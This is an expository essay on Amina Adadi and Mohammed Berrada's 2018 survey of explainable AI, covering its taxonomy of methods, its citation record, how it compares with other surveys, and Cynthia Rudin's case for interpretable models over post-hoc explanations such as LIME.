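# Amina Adadi's Survey of Explainable AI: Its Influence and the Case Against Post-Hoc Explanation

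## What the 2018 survey says and the distinctions it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research on making the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it concerns black-box models, whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Often this is because the model is too complex. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. There can be millions of these connections, and nobody can tell from their strengths why one applicant got a loan and another did not. A model can also be a black box because it is secret. PHG Foundation (2024), a British health-policy institute, points out that a secret model may be perfectly comprehensible to anyone who has access to it. The American case Loomis v. Wisconsin concerned COMPAS, a program that scores how likely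 a defendant is to reoffend. Its method was a trade secret, so the judge could not see how it had arrived at the score.

Work on explanation began in the mid-1970s. The expert systems of the following decade, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists, could justify a conclusion by listing the chain of rules behind it. But they were inflexible, and researchers largely forgot about explanation as they turned to learning from data and pursued accuracy. Interest returned with the success of neural networks. In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started an XAI programme of 11 projects. In May 2018 the European Union's data protection regulation took effect, with provisions that many lawyers and researchers read as a "right to explanation".

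In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada of Sidi Mohamed Ben Abdellah University in Fez, Morocco, set out to map the revived literature on explainable AI for newcomers. *IEEE Access* published the survey on 16 September 2018 (volume 6, pages 52138–52160), and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

Adadi and Berrada searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Google Scholar, CiteSeer and ScienceDirect, and added preprints from arXiv. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of work from 2004 to 2018, pairing words such as "interpretable", "transparency", "black box" and "explainable" with terms for AI in general or for particular techniques ("deep learning", "decision tree"). They then followed the references and citations of these papers, which gave them 381 papers in total. For discussion they favoured heavily cited work that covered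 their themes well, so the survey is a better guide to what researchers were reading in 2018 than to which methods worked.

### Why explain at all

Adadi and Berrada find four reasons in the literature for wanting explanations, and they admit that these overlap. People may want an explanation to justify a decision, especially an unexpected one. They then usually need a reason for that outcome rather than an account of how the system works. Engineers may want an explanation to control a system, since knowing how it behaves helps them find its flaws and debug it. They may also want to improve the system, and knowing why it produced an output helps them make the next version better. Finally, people may want to discover something new from a system. For example, AlphaGo Zero plays Go far better than any person, and players would like to know what strategies it has found.

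Zerilli (2022), a philosopher, cites the survey when observing that most XAI research deals with justification and gives less attention to the aims of control and improvement. In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) divide the field into two cultures, one that explains models to the people they affect and one that examines models to find out what is wrong with them. They think researchers have neglected the second. An explanation that does not match what the model computed can satisfy a loan applicant and still be useless to an engineer looking for a fault.

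In June 2017 Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, questioned the value of explanations in a Sydney talk reported in Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. Drawing on psychology, he argued that people asked to account for a decision do not reveal how they made it. "They make a decision first, and then you ask", he said, and the explanation they come up with may not be the true one. Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don’t*, quotes the passage and, as a statistician, finds part of it reasonable. That December, Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017) still described the speech as one side of an ongoing dispute. Adadi and Berrada report that Norvig's alternative was to judge whether a system is credible by watching its outputs over time.

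*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* concedes that explainability, though an essential property, is not always necessary. It is expensive to build in, and questioning a system about its decisions takes time. How much a system needs depends on how opaque the algorithm is and how well the application tolerates mistakes. A program that diagnoses patients needs much more than one that picks advertisements, where a bad pick does almost no harm. This position is more modest than the one in the paper's abstract, which calls XAI the "sine qua non" of steady progress in AI. It also leaves the sharper half of Norvig's remark unanswered, because it does not say how anyone would know that an explanation composed after the decision is the real one.

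### Sorting the methods

The survey arranges the literature along four axes: methods of explanation, measurement of explanations, human perception of explanations, and a fourth headed "explain or predict". The methods axis is by far the fullest, and the survey organises it with three pairs of terms.

An inherently interpretable model is simple or constrained enough for people to understand directly. Adadi and Berrada's examples include short lists of if-then rules and scoring systems that add up a few small whole numbers. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces without changing the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a later survey, classifies most XAI techniques as post-hoc.

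Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. Adadi and Berrada think global explanations suit decisions about populations, such as those based on trends in drug consumption. They add that global explanations are hard to achieve for models with more than a handful of parameters, so people tend to settle for local ones.

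The third distinction is between model-specific methods, which work on only one type of model, and model-agnostic methods, which work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. The drawback of model-specific methods, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* (2022) repeats, is that anyone who wants a particular form of explanation has to pick from the models that allow it, and may have to pass over one that predicts better. Adadi and Berrada attribute a surge of interest in model-agnostic methods to this drawback, and they sort those methods by technique.

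| Family | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | Draws how the output moves as an input changes, or draws a simpler stand-in for the model | Partial dependence plots, which show the average effect of an input; individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate line for every case and so keep differences that the average hides |
| Knowledge extraction | Puts what a network has learned into a more readable form | Rule extraction; distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large one |
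| Influence methods | Traces how much an input or an internal part matters to the output | Sensitivity analysis; feature importance; layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Example-based explanation | Picks out or constructs telling cases | Prototypes (typical cases) and criticisms (cases the prototypes represent badly); counterfactuals, the smallest change that would have led to a different decision |

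The survey's categories are not strict. It lists layer-wise relevance propagation among the model-agnostic methods, even though the technique works backwards from a network's output through its layers and so needs access to the inside of the network. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which borrows from the survey, describes its classifications as rough, neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. It also notes that inherently interpretable models are model-specific, while post-hoc methods are usually model-agnostic.

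### One patient, two kinds of explanation

The survey's best example comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients hospitals should admit and which they could treat as outpatients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* puts the average cost of inpatient care at 18 to 28 times that of outpatient care, so hospitals have good reason to treat patients as outpatients when it is safe. At first the network looked much more accurate than classical statistical methods. But according to Adadi and Berrada, extensive testing showed that it had inferred that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die and should not be admitted.

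Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous. *How transparency changed over time*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains that hospitals knew this and gave asthmatic patients aggressive care, which worked well enough that they survived more often than other patients. The network had picked up a real pattern in the records, but acting on it would have meant withholding the care that produced it.

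Suppose a doctor wants to know why this network gave one patient a low score. The patient, invented for this example, is 50 years old and has asthma and a fever, and the network predicts a 3% risk of death. The best-known tool for explaining such a prediction is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME builds a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a black box, but only for inputs similar to the one being explained.

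1. LIME first needs a description of the case in terms that a person can read. For this patient it might be a row of yes-or-no facts: asthma, fever, over 65, low blood pressure. For a text the terms would be words, and for a photograph, patches of the image. Sokol, who teaches a course on explainability, calls this the interpretable representation.
2. It then generates a large number of imaginary neighbours by changing some of the facts at random. One has no asthma, another has no fever, a third is older and has low blood pressure.
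3. It runs every neighbour through the network and records the predicted risk. At no point does it look inside.
4. Each neighbour gets a weight according to how closely it resembles the real patient, so that near copies count for a lot and distant ones for very little.
5. LIME now fits a simple formula to these results, usually a weighted sum of a few facts. Write *f*(*z*) for the network's prediction on neighbour *z*, *g*(*z*) for the formula's, and *π*(*z*) for the weight from step 4. The method looks for the *g* that makes the sum of *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² over all neighbours as small as possible, while keeping down the number of facts that *g* may use.
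6. The numbers in the fitted formula are the explanation. They might be: fever, plus one percentage point; asthma, minus four.

Such a list is a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP, the main alternative to LIME, also produces one. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, and scores each input by its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

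The doctor might well be alarmed to see "asthma, minus four", and the explanation would then have served its purpose. But it covers only one patient. To find out whether the network treats all asthmatics this way or only those who resemble this one, the doctor would have to get explanations for many more predictions. If nobody asked about a patient with asthma, the fault would stay hidden. The minus four also exists only in the surrogate, so deleting it would not change the network.

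An additive model, which the survey lists among its inherently interpretable examples for this same pneumonia problem, works differently. It calculates a patient's risk as a sum of separate terms:

log-odds of death = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

The log-odds are a rescaled probability, *b* is a fixed starting value, and each *f* is a curve that the model learns from the data for one input. Anyone can plot the curves. The asthma term has two values, one for patients with asthma and one for those without, so a researcher can see, without examining individual patients, that the model lowers the predicted risk of every asthmatic. Because the term is part of the calculation, correcting it changes the predictions, and the researcher can work out by how much.

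Neither explanation includes the reason for the pattern, which had to come from someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. The additive model makes the odd result visible to such a person. The case also counts against Norvig's suggestion of watching outputs over time, at least in this setting. As long as hospitals kept giving asthmatics extra care, those patients would have kept surviving, and each new record would have seemed to confirm the network's low scores. The mistake would have been discovered only after doctors had begun to follow the network's advice.

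### What Adadi and Berrada held back from claiming

Adadi and Berrada caution that no theory guarantees that a simple surrogate represents the complex model it stands in for. Its explanations may therefore lack faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. *Annexe 3*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, explains why this is hard to fix. A surrogate has to be simple enough for people to understand but complex enough to capture what the original does, and because it is an approximation, it often misses how inputs act jointly. Adadi and Berrada extend the concern to model-agnostic methods in general, which they report are popular. These methods are convenient, but they tend to rely on surrogates, which makes their explanations less accurate. A model-specific method works on the model directly and can be more exact.

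Adadi and Berrada found very little work on the measurement axis, which concerns how explanations are evaluated. Accounts of the survey put the share of papers that evaluate explanations at 5%. The survey recommends a scheme with three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, specialists use the explanations in their real work. At the middle level, lay people do a simplified task. The least demanding level involves no people and relies on a measure that earlier human studies have validated. Results at the middle level were already mixed. In one experiment the survey describes, people predicted a model's behavior better when the model was transparent and had few inputs, but the experimenters found no significant difference in how far people trusted it or how often they made mistakes.

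A related complaint, on the perception axis, is that the people who design explanations seldom ask what people want from them. The survey draws here on the computer scientist Tim Miller, who had reviewed the relevant philosophy and psychology. Miller found that people ask contrastive questions (why this and not that?), that they expect one or two causes rather than the full list, and that explaining is a kind of conversation in which the explainer has to allow for what the other person already believes. LIME's short list fits the second finding fairly well, but it isn't conversational or adapted to what the other person already believes.

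The survey's heading presents "explain or predict" as the antithesis of XAI. The supposed conflict is the accuracy–interpretability trade-off, the claim that a more understandable model must predict less well. Adadi and Berrada claim less in the text than the heading suggests. They describe the trade-off as a challenge that holds back the use of inherently interpretable models, citing two earlier papers, and add that such a model loses some predictive power because its structure is restricted. They advise that "intrinsic interpretable models are sufficient" where a model with a reasonably small number of components is accurate enough for the task, and that post-hoc explanation becomes necessary where the task calls for a complicated and highly accurate model.

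Adadi and Berrada reviewed papers and did not train competing models on the same data, so their claim of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability repeats a common belief in 2018 and is not a measurement. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later reported no strict trade-off on tabular data, the rows and columns in which hospitals and banks keep their records. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) rejects the trade-off as a reason for using black boxes where the stakes are high. The survey's advice also depends on judging whether a task is too complicated for a simple model before trying one, but the survey gives no way to make that judgement.

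## How the survey is cited and how it compares with two others

Adadi and Berrada describe *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* in its abstract as an "entry point" for researchers and practitioners, and thousands of papers have since cited it. For *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026) searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for publications on the subject from 2016 onwards. Adadi and Berrada's survey has 5,507 citations, the third most among the 1,521 documents left after duplicates and incomplete records were removed. A later survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and nine co-authors (2020) is first with 8,402, and Rudin's paper against explaining black boxes is second with 8,270. The paper that introduced LIME is fourth with 4,905. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*, by Guidotti,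 Monreale and colleagues, came out in the same year as Adadi and Berrada's survey and is fifth with 4,500.

Five of the ten most cited works are surveys or tutorials, which Shrinivasa and colleagues attribute to the need to consolidate knowledge in a fast-changing field. Their ranking covers only the documents their search found. The top ten does not include the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, one of the most cited in the field, so the survey's third place applies only to this collection.

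An earlier count shows how quickly the survey's citations grew. *Machine Learning Research Trends in Africa* (Ezugwu, Oyelade and colleagues, 2023) used the Web of Science, a commercial index, to study machine-learning papers with at least one author in Africa. By the end of 2021, the survey had 675 citations, compared with an average of 11 for articles in the study. Only a paper about Ranger, a program for fitting a popular type of predictive model, had more, with 683. The survey gained 435 of its citations, nearly two-thirds, in 2021 alone, the most of any paper in the study that year.

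The counts of 675 and 5,507 differ partly because they were taken at different times and partly because the indexes cover different works. The Web of Science includes journals and conference proceedings selected by its editors, while OpenAlex collects records from many sources and so finds more citing papers. Crossref explains in *More metadata for machines* that its count includes only references from other works registered with it. The search engine Scinapse shows 3,869 citations for *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, about 1,600 fewer than Shrinivasa and colleagues found in OpenAlex, but its page has no date, so the difference could come from timing, coverage or both.

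### What authors use it for

Many authors cite the survey for something that any introduction to the subject could have given them. Shrinivasa and colleagues, for example, cite it with Guidotti's survey to define explainable AI. Other papers cite it alongside several other references to support the claim that interest in XAI has grown quickly, or that researchers seldom evaluate explanations systematically.

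Other papers take more from Adadi's survey. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* borrows its classifications. The 2022 survey of XAI for the Internet of Things repeats Adadi's point about the drawback of model-specific methods, and Zerilli draws on Adadi for an observation about which aims the field neglects. Some authors use the survey as a source of data, quoting its figure of 5% for the share of papers that evaluate explanations.

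Outright disagreement is harder to find. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* comes closest among these papers when it calls the categories rough, but it still uses them. We can't estimate from a handful of examples what share of the five thousand citations falls under each use. A paper that cites the survey for a passing definition adds as much to that total as one that borrows its framework.

A citation also doesn't mean that the citing author agrees. Shrinivasa and colleagues cite Rudin for the concern that opaque models are dangerous where the stakes are high, and then present explainable AI as the response. Rudin shares the concern, but in the title of her paper she tells people to stop explaining black boxes. Shrinivasa and colleagues also take the high citation counts of papers like hers as a sign of progress towards inherently interpretable models, but a paper can collect thousands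 of citations without anyone building the models it recommends. Citation counts for individual authors can mislead too. Of the first 16 people on the study's list of influential authors, 12 are co-authors of the Barredo Arrieta survey, and for several of them that one paper accounts for nearly all their citations. Crossref illustrates the general problem with the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which has fewer citations in its count than thousands of other works.

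*Mapping the Research Landscape of Transparent AI in University Assessment*, by Manganello, Nico and Boccuzzi, provides some better evidence that people use the survey as a way into the field. It reviews 72 Scopus-indexed papers from 2019 to 2025 about AI systems that grade students or predict how they will do. These papers cite Adadi and Berrada 11 times, more than any other work the study singles out as foundational. They cite the LIME paper, which is also in that group, three times. The researchers call the survey the "foundational framework" of their area.

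That seems too strong for a work cited in about one paper in seven, and a co-citation map from the same study also suggests a more modest role. In the map, Manganello and colleagues link two works whenever a later paper cites both. The survey has only 24 links, about two per citation, while the LIME paper has 39 from three citations and a study of university dropout has 57 from four. Papers that cite the survey apparently cite few of the other works on the map, as one would expect if they used it as a single general reference in their introductions. Manganello and colleagues warn that with only 72 papers, some of the patterns may be coincidence.

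Adadi and Berrada's survey is the first of six entries in *Surveys*, a University of Alberta reading list on explainable AI. The order is neither alphabetical nor chronological, so its placement may be deliberate, although the list includes no explanation. Guidotti's and Barredo Arrieta's surveys are not on the list.

### Three ways of sorting the same methods

Adadi and Berrada sort methods with three pairs of terms: inherently interpretable or post-hoc, local or global, model-specific or model-agnostic. Guidotti and colleagues, who worked at the University of Pisa and Italy's National Research Council, start instead from the problem that somebody wants to solve. Write *b* for the black box, *X* for a set of inputs and *x* for one of them. Their four problems are then:

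- **Model explanation:** find a readable model *c* that imitates *b* across the whole of *X*.
- **Outcome explanation:** give a readable account of why *b* produced the particular answer *b*(*x*).
- **Model inspection:** show some property of *b*, such as how its output changes when one input rises. This doesn't require a model that imitates *b*.
- **Transparent box design:** do without *b*, and train a readable model *c* on the original data.

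The first two correspond roughly to global and local explanation. The third separates surrogate models, which replace the black box with something simpler, from partial dependence plots, which only show how it behaves. Adadi and Berrada list both under "visualisation". A surrogate can misrepresent the black box because it is a different model, whereas a partial dependence plot uses the black box's own predictions.

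Guidotti and colleagues then record what form each explanation takes (a decision tree, a set of rules, scores for the inputs, a highlighted part of an image), which types of black box the method can explain, and whether it works on tables, images or text. They write in the abstract of *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* that this should help a researcher who knows the problem, the type of black box and the explanation wanted to find the proposals that fit. Suppose a hospital has a neural network trained on a table of patient records, and a doctor wants to know which facts affected the prediction for one patient. The doctor can look under outcome explanation for methods that score the inputs and work on tabular data, and will find LIME. Adadi and Berrada do not sort methods by type of data, so the doctor would have to read about each local method in their survey to learn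 which ones researchers had designed for photographs.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define a system as explainable if it gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its working clear or easy to understand. These audiences include expert users such as doctors, people affected by the decisions, regulators, managers and the system's developers. In the pneumonia example, a list giving "asthma, minus four" might alert a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous. It would mean little to most patients, and a developer would want to know whether the network treats every asthmatic that way. Adadi and Berrada also discuss the people who receive explanations, but on a separate axis, so they give a method the same label whoever reads its output.

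Adadi and Berrada treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as near-synonyms, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish them. They use interpretability for a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to a person as it stands, and explainability for the active steps that a model or its makers take to clarify what it does.

Their main division is between transparent models, their name for inherently interpretable ones, and post-hoc methods. They split post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific, and add a second taxonomy for deep learning. They also distinguish three levels of transparency. A person can work through a simulatable model unaided. A decomposable model is too big for that, but each of its parts makes sense separately. A person can follow the procedure that produced an algorithmically transparent model, but only with mathematical tools. A list of five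 rules is simulatable. A reader would have to study a list of fifty rules in parts, and a list of several thousand might be no easier to follow than a black box. Adadi and Berrada say that an inherently interpretable model should have a reasonably small number of components, but they have no terms for how interpretability changes as that number grows.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues end their survey by presenting explanation as one requirement of responsible AI, alongside fairness, accountability, privacy and safety, a subject the other two surveys hardly cover. These requirements can conflict. For example, an explanation detailed enough to satisfy a regulator might also reveal confidential data or a company's trade secrets. The paper overtook Adadi and Berrada's in citations despite coming out more than a year later. Its breadth may be one reason, since people who write about AI ethics or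 regulation also have reason to cite it, but the citation counts can't confirm this.

Two examples, LIME and Bayesian Rule Lists, make the differences easier to see. Bayesian Rule Lists, which Adadi and Berrada also use as an example, learns a short sequence of if-then rules from data.

| Survey | LIME | A short rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Adadi and Berrada | Post-hoc, local and model-agnostic; listed under visualisation, as a surrogate model | Inherently interpretable and global |
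| Guidotti and colleagues | Outcome explanation; scores for the inputs; any black box; any type of data | Transparent box design; decision rules; no black box to open; tabular data |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Post-hoc and model-agnostic; both an explanation by simplification and a local explanation | Transparent model; rule-based; simulatable while it stays short |

All three surveys give the same account of how LIME and the rule list work, but they label LIME differently because they sort methods by different criteria. Guidotti and colleagues sort by output, which for LIME is a set of scores. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort mainly by how a method works, and LIME works by fitting a simpler model. Adadi and Berrada put LIME under "visualisation" because they file all surrogate models there. This is the least helpful label, because LIME's output is a short list of numbers that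 doesn't need to be drawn.

### Whether the criticism of Guidotti was fair

In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada explain why they think earlier works leave a need for a new survey. They describe one as a good discussion but not a survey, another as covering only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), and another as dealing only with how to measure interpretability. They credit Guidotti and colleagues with covering every type of black box, but complain that their survey "emphasized only interpretability's mechanisms", ignoring other matters such as evaluation, and that it has so much technical detail that the methods are hard to understand quickly.

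The first complaint is right about the emphasis, but "ignoring" is too strong. Guidotti and colleagues name accuracy and fidelity as desirable in an interpretable model. A simple way to measure fidelity, also called faithfulness, is to count how often the imitation gives the same answer as the black box. They discuss using a model's size, such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree, as a rough measure of its complexity. They also note that what counts as understandable depends on the user's expertise and available time. They don't review the research on evaluating explanations or test the methods against each other.

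Adadi and Berrada did not test the methods against each other either. They treated evaluation as a separate axis, found very little work on it, and recommended a scheme that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had proposed the year before. This drew attention to a gap that Guidotti's group later worked on. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), a team that included Guidotti, extended his group's earlier survey with quantitative comparisons of explanation methods' faithfulness, stability, robustness and running time. Whether or not the criticism prompted them, they evidently thought the first survey needed these comparisons.

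Whether the second complaint is fair depends on the reader. A newcomer would probably find Guidotti's long tables of methods hard to get through, and Adadi and Berrada wrote for newcomers. But the tables are meant for people who already have a black box and need a method for it. Adadi and Berrada's looser categories would mislead those people, because their survey lists layer-wise relevance propagation as model-agnostic. Someone who could query a model but not see inside it might choose that technique and find it unusable.

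### What later reviews kept

The three pairs of terms are still in use. Das and Rad, in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, classify methods by their scope, by the way they work and by their usage. Scope means local or global, and usage includes whether a method is inherently interpretable or post-hoc. The 2025 survey that classes most XAI techniques as post-hoc uses the same terms. Adadi and Berrada collected the terms from earlier work. LIME's inventors, for example, had put "model-agnostic" into its name two years before. The survey presented the pairs together, and thousands of readers came across them there.

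Later surveys have made less use of Adadi and Berrada's four families of technique (visualisation, knowledge extraction, influence methods and examples). Das and Rad instead divide methods into those that change the inputs and watch the output, as LIME does, and those that send a signal backwards through the network. Vilone and Longo, who set out to extend the existing taxonomies, add the format of the output: numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture. Guidotti and colleagues had recorded something very similar for each method in 2018, so on this point their scheme is closer to Vilone and Longo's than Adadi and Berrada's is.

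By 2022 there were enough of these schemes to need a review of their own. Speith, in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, describes the large number of publications as "an almost insurmountable wall" for anyone who wants to get started in the field. Taxonomies can help, but researchers kept producing new ones. Adadi and Berrada had justified their survey by saying that the field lacked organisation, and four years later newcomers had to choose between competing ways of organising it. Some taxonomies sort methods by how they function, some by what they produce, and some by more abstract distinctions such as the three pairs. This is why LIME has three different labels in the table above, none of them exactly wrong.

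New surveys of explainable AI are still being published. Mersha, Lam and colleagues introduce theirs, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, with the familiar argument that existing studies have covered the concepts and general principles, but a comprehensive and detailed review is still missing.

Saeed and Omlin (2023), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, instead surveyed other surveys and collected the problems those surveys had left open. One is the lack of formal definitions. Adadi and Berrada wrote in 2018 that none of the field's many words for "understandable" was specific enough to formalise, because each depends on the user's expertise and preferences. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' 2020 definition makes this dependence explicit but gives no test of whether a particular audience has understood. Saeed and Omlin also group challenges by whether they arise in design, development or deployment.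 This is closer to how an engineer would meet them than any list of techniques.

Speith doubts that any one of the existing approaches is enough to classify the field's methods, and suggests a combined taxonomy, a database of methods, and a decision tree that leads people to a suitable method through a series of questions. The last two would do what Guidotti and colleagues wanted their tables to do, and people could also keep adding to the database. A hospital could use either to choose a method, but it wouldn't learn whether the method's explanations are faithful to the hospital's network unless somebody had tested the method and entered the results.

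## Rudin's argument for interpretable models instead of explained black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, posted the first version of *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* in November 2018, two months after Adadi and Berrada's survey came out. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper the following year. Its 67 references do not include the survey, but Rudin does complain that all the recent reviews she knew of implied that accurate models usually have to be hard to understand, and that none recognised how different an explained black box is from an interpretable model. The first half of this complaint fits Adadi and Berrada better than the second, since they do separate inherently interpretable models from post-hoc explanations.

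Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are not faithful enough to rely on when a decision could put someone in jail. She thinks an interpretable model could predict as well as a black box in most such cases. Black boxes stay in use partly because companies make money from secret models. She concludes that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

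### Can an explanation be fully faithful?

If a post-hoc explanation gave the same answer as its model for every possible input, by the same calculation, it would be the model in a form people can follow, and nobody would need the black box. So an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere, and its users usually don't know where.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with its model 90% of the time. If a black box rated 100 defendants as high risk and 900 as low risk, a surrogate model that rated everybody low risk would agree with it 90% of the time, but would disagree about all 100 people whom a judge might keep in jail. Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust them, and so nobody can trust the black box. The last step goes too far, because a black box might have a good record that people can check without any explanation,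 though the explanation gives them no extra reason to trust it.

The explanation can also be wrong in the 900 matching cases, because two models can reach the same answer for different reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to scores from COMPAS, the secret program for predicting reoffending. Race still mattered in this model after it allowed for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear and may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so race could appear in a surrogate as the reason for a score that COMPAS calculated from the other two. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

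An explanation can also be correct and still leave out too much. A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not why those parts lead to a particular classification. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

Some philosophers answer that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats the particles of a gas as if they did not interact. Their interactions make almost no difference to the gas's behavior at low pressure and high temperature, and ignoring them makes it easier to see what does affect it. The philosopher Will Fleisher argues that LIME simplifies in a similar way, by ignoring most of a network's calculation to pick out the inputs that made a difference to one decision.

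In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees that falsehood alone is not a fault, but she thinks some simplifications are harmful. In 2021, a pollution model at the Dutch health institute RIVM saved computation by counting nitrogen from roads only up to 5 km away, but it counted nitrogen from farms over much longer distances, so it put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan objects to simplifications that distort something that affects the result, and she proposes ways to test for them. One test requires the explanation to give the same decision as the black box in every case, which is close to what Rudin demands. Another removes the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the black box still makes the same decision. If LIME's list for a pneumonia patient contained only fever and asthma, a researcher would remove the patient's age and blood pressure and check whether the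 network's prediction stayed the same.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run the second test. From the available evidence, she concluded that LIME, SHAP and the leading counterfactual methods often fail as simplifications and probably distort things that matter. Fleisher's defence shows that an unfaithful explanation could be good enough, but Rudin may still be right about the methods people use.

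In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) add that Rudin's objection is much stronger against model-agnostic methods than against those that look inside the model. They also point out that an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault. Rudin partly concedes this with the example of a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine and not the state of the patient's lungs. Even an explained black box, she writes, would have revealed the problem. Explanations that are only sometimes right can help an engineer find faults, but they are not enough for a defendant, who needs the explanation of their own case to be right.

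### Does an equally accurate interpretable model exist?

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are necessarily more accurate than interpretable models. This matters because people might accept poor explanations in exchange for much better predictions. She points to a chart from the announcement of DARPA's XAI programme, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. Its axes have no units, and it isn't based on data. *Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces several similar drawings and notes that people often treat interpretability as inversely proportional to accuracy.

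Her own account of why good simple models should exist uses the Rashomon set, meaning all the models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman described the "Rashomon effect" in 2001, naming it after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If *ε* is the loss of accuracy that people are willing to accept, the set contains every model *f* for which

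accuracy(*f*) ≥ accuracy(best model) − *ε*

Suppose researchers test five models on 1,000 past cases and set *ε* at one percentage point, or 10 cases. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Correct predictions | In the Rashomon set? |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (hundreds of small decision trees added together) | 700 | Yes |
| Neural network | 698 | Yes |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 695 | Yes |
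| List of three rules | 692 | Yes |
| One rule | 660 | No |

The three-rule list makes eight fewer correct predictions per thousand than the best model. A model that is right 70% of the time would typically get about 14 more or fewer right on another thousand people by chance, so a gap of eight is weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

Rudin's argument is about cases where nobody has yet looked for a simple model, unlike the one in the table, where somebody has already found the short list. Limited data often can't determine which of many models is best, so the Rashomon set is large, and a large and varied set probably includes something simple. If one model in a million is simple enough to understand, a Rashomon set of 1,000 models probably contains none, while one of 50 million contains about 50. This assumes that simple models are as common among the accurate ones as among the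 rest. Crook and colleagues object that Rudin shows neither that the sets are usually large nor that large ones contain simple models. She is fairly cautious herself, writing that she "suspects" large sets are common and that interpretable models should turn up across domains if the theory holds.

*Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, recommends fitting several different types of model to the same data. If many of them do as well as the best one, within the margin of error, then many untried models might too. Adadi and Berrada give no way to tell when a task is too complicated for a simple model, and this easy check would at least give some evidence for a particular dataset.

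### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS with a model from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program that learns short lists of if-then rules. The whole model is:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
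4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases it gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules

The user chooses *λ*. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Trying every possible list could take impractically long, even for a fairly small dataset, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard large groups of lists without examining them. It found the best list for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute.

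On those data, the three rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, while the rules need only age, sex and number of prior offences. A longer form is more likely to contain a typing error. If 1% of entries contain one, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three. A judge can also see what the rules leave out. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know they are supposed to allow for it themselves.

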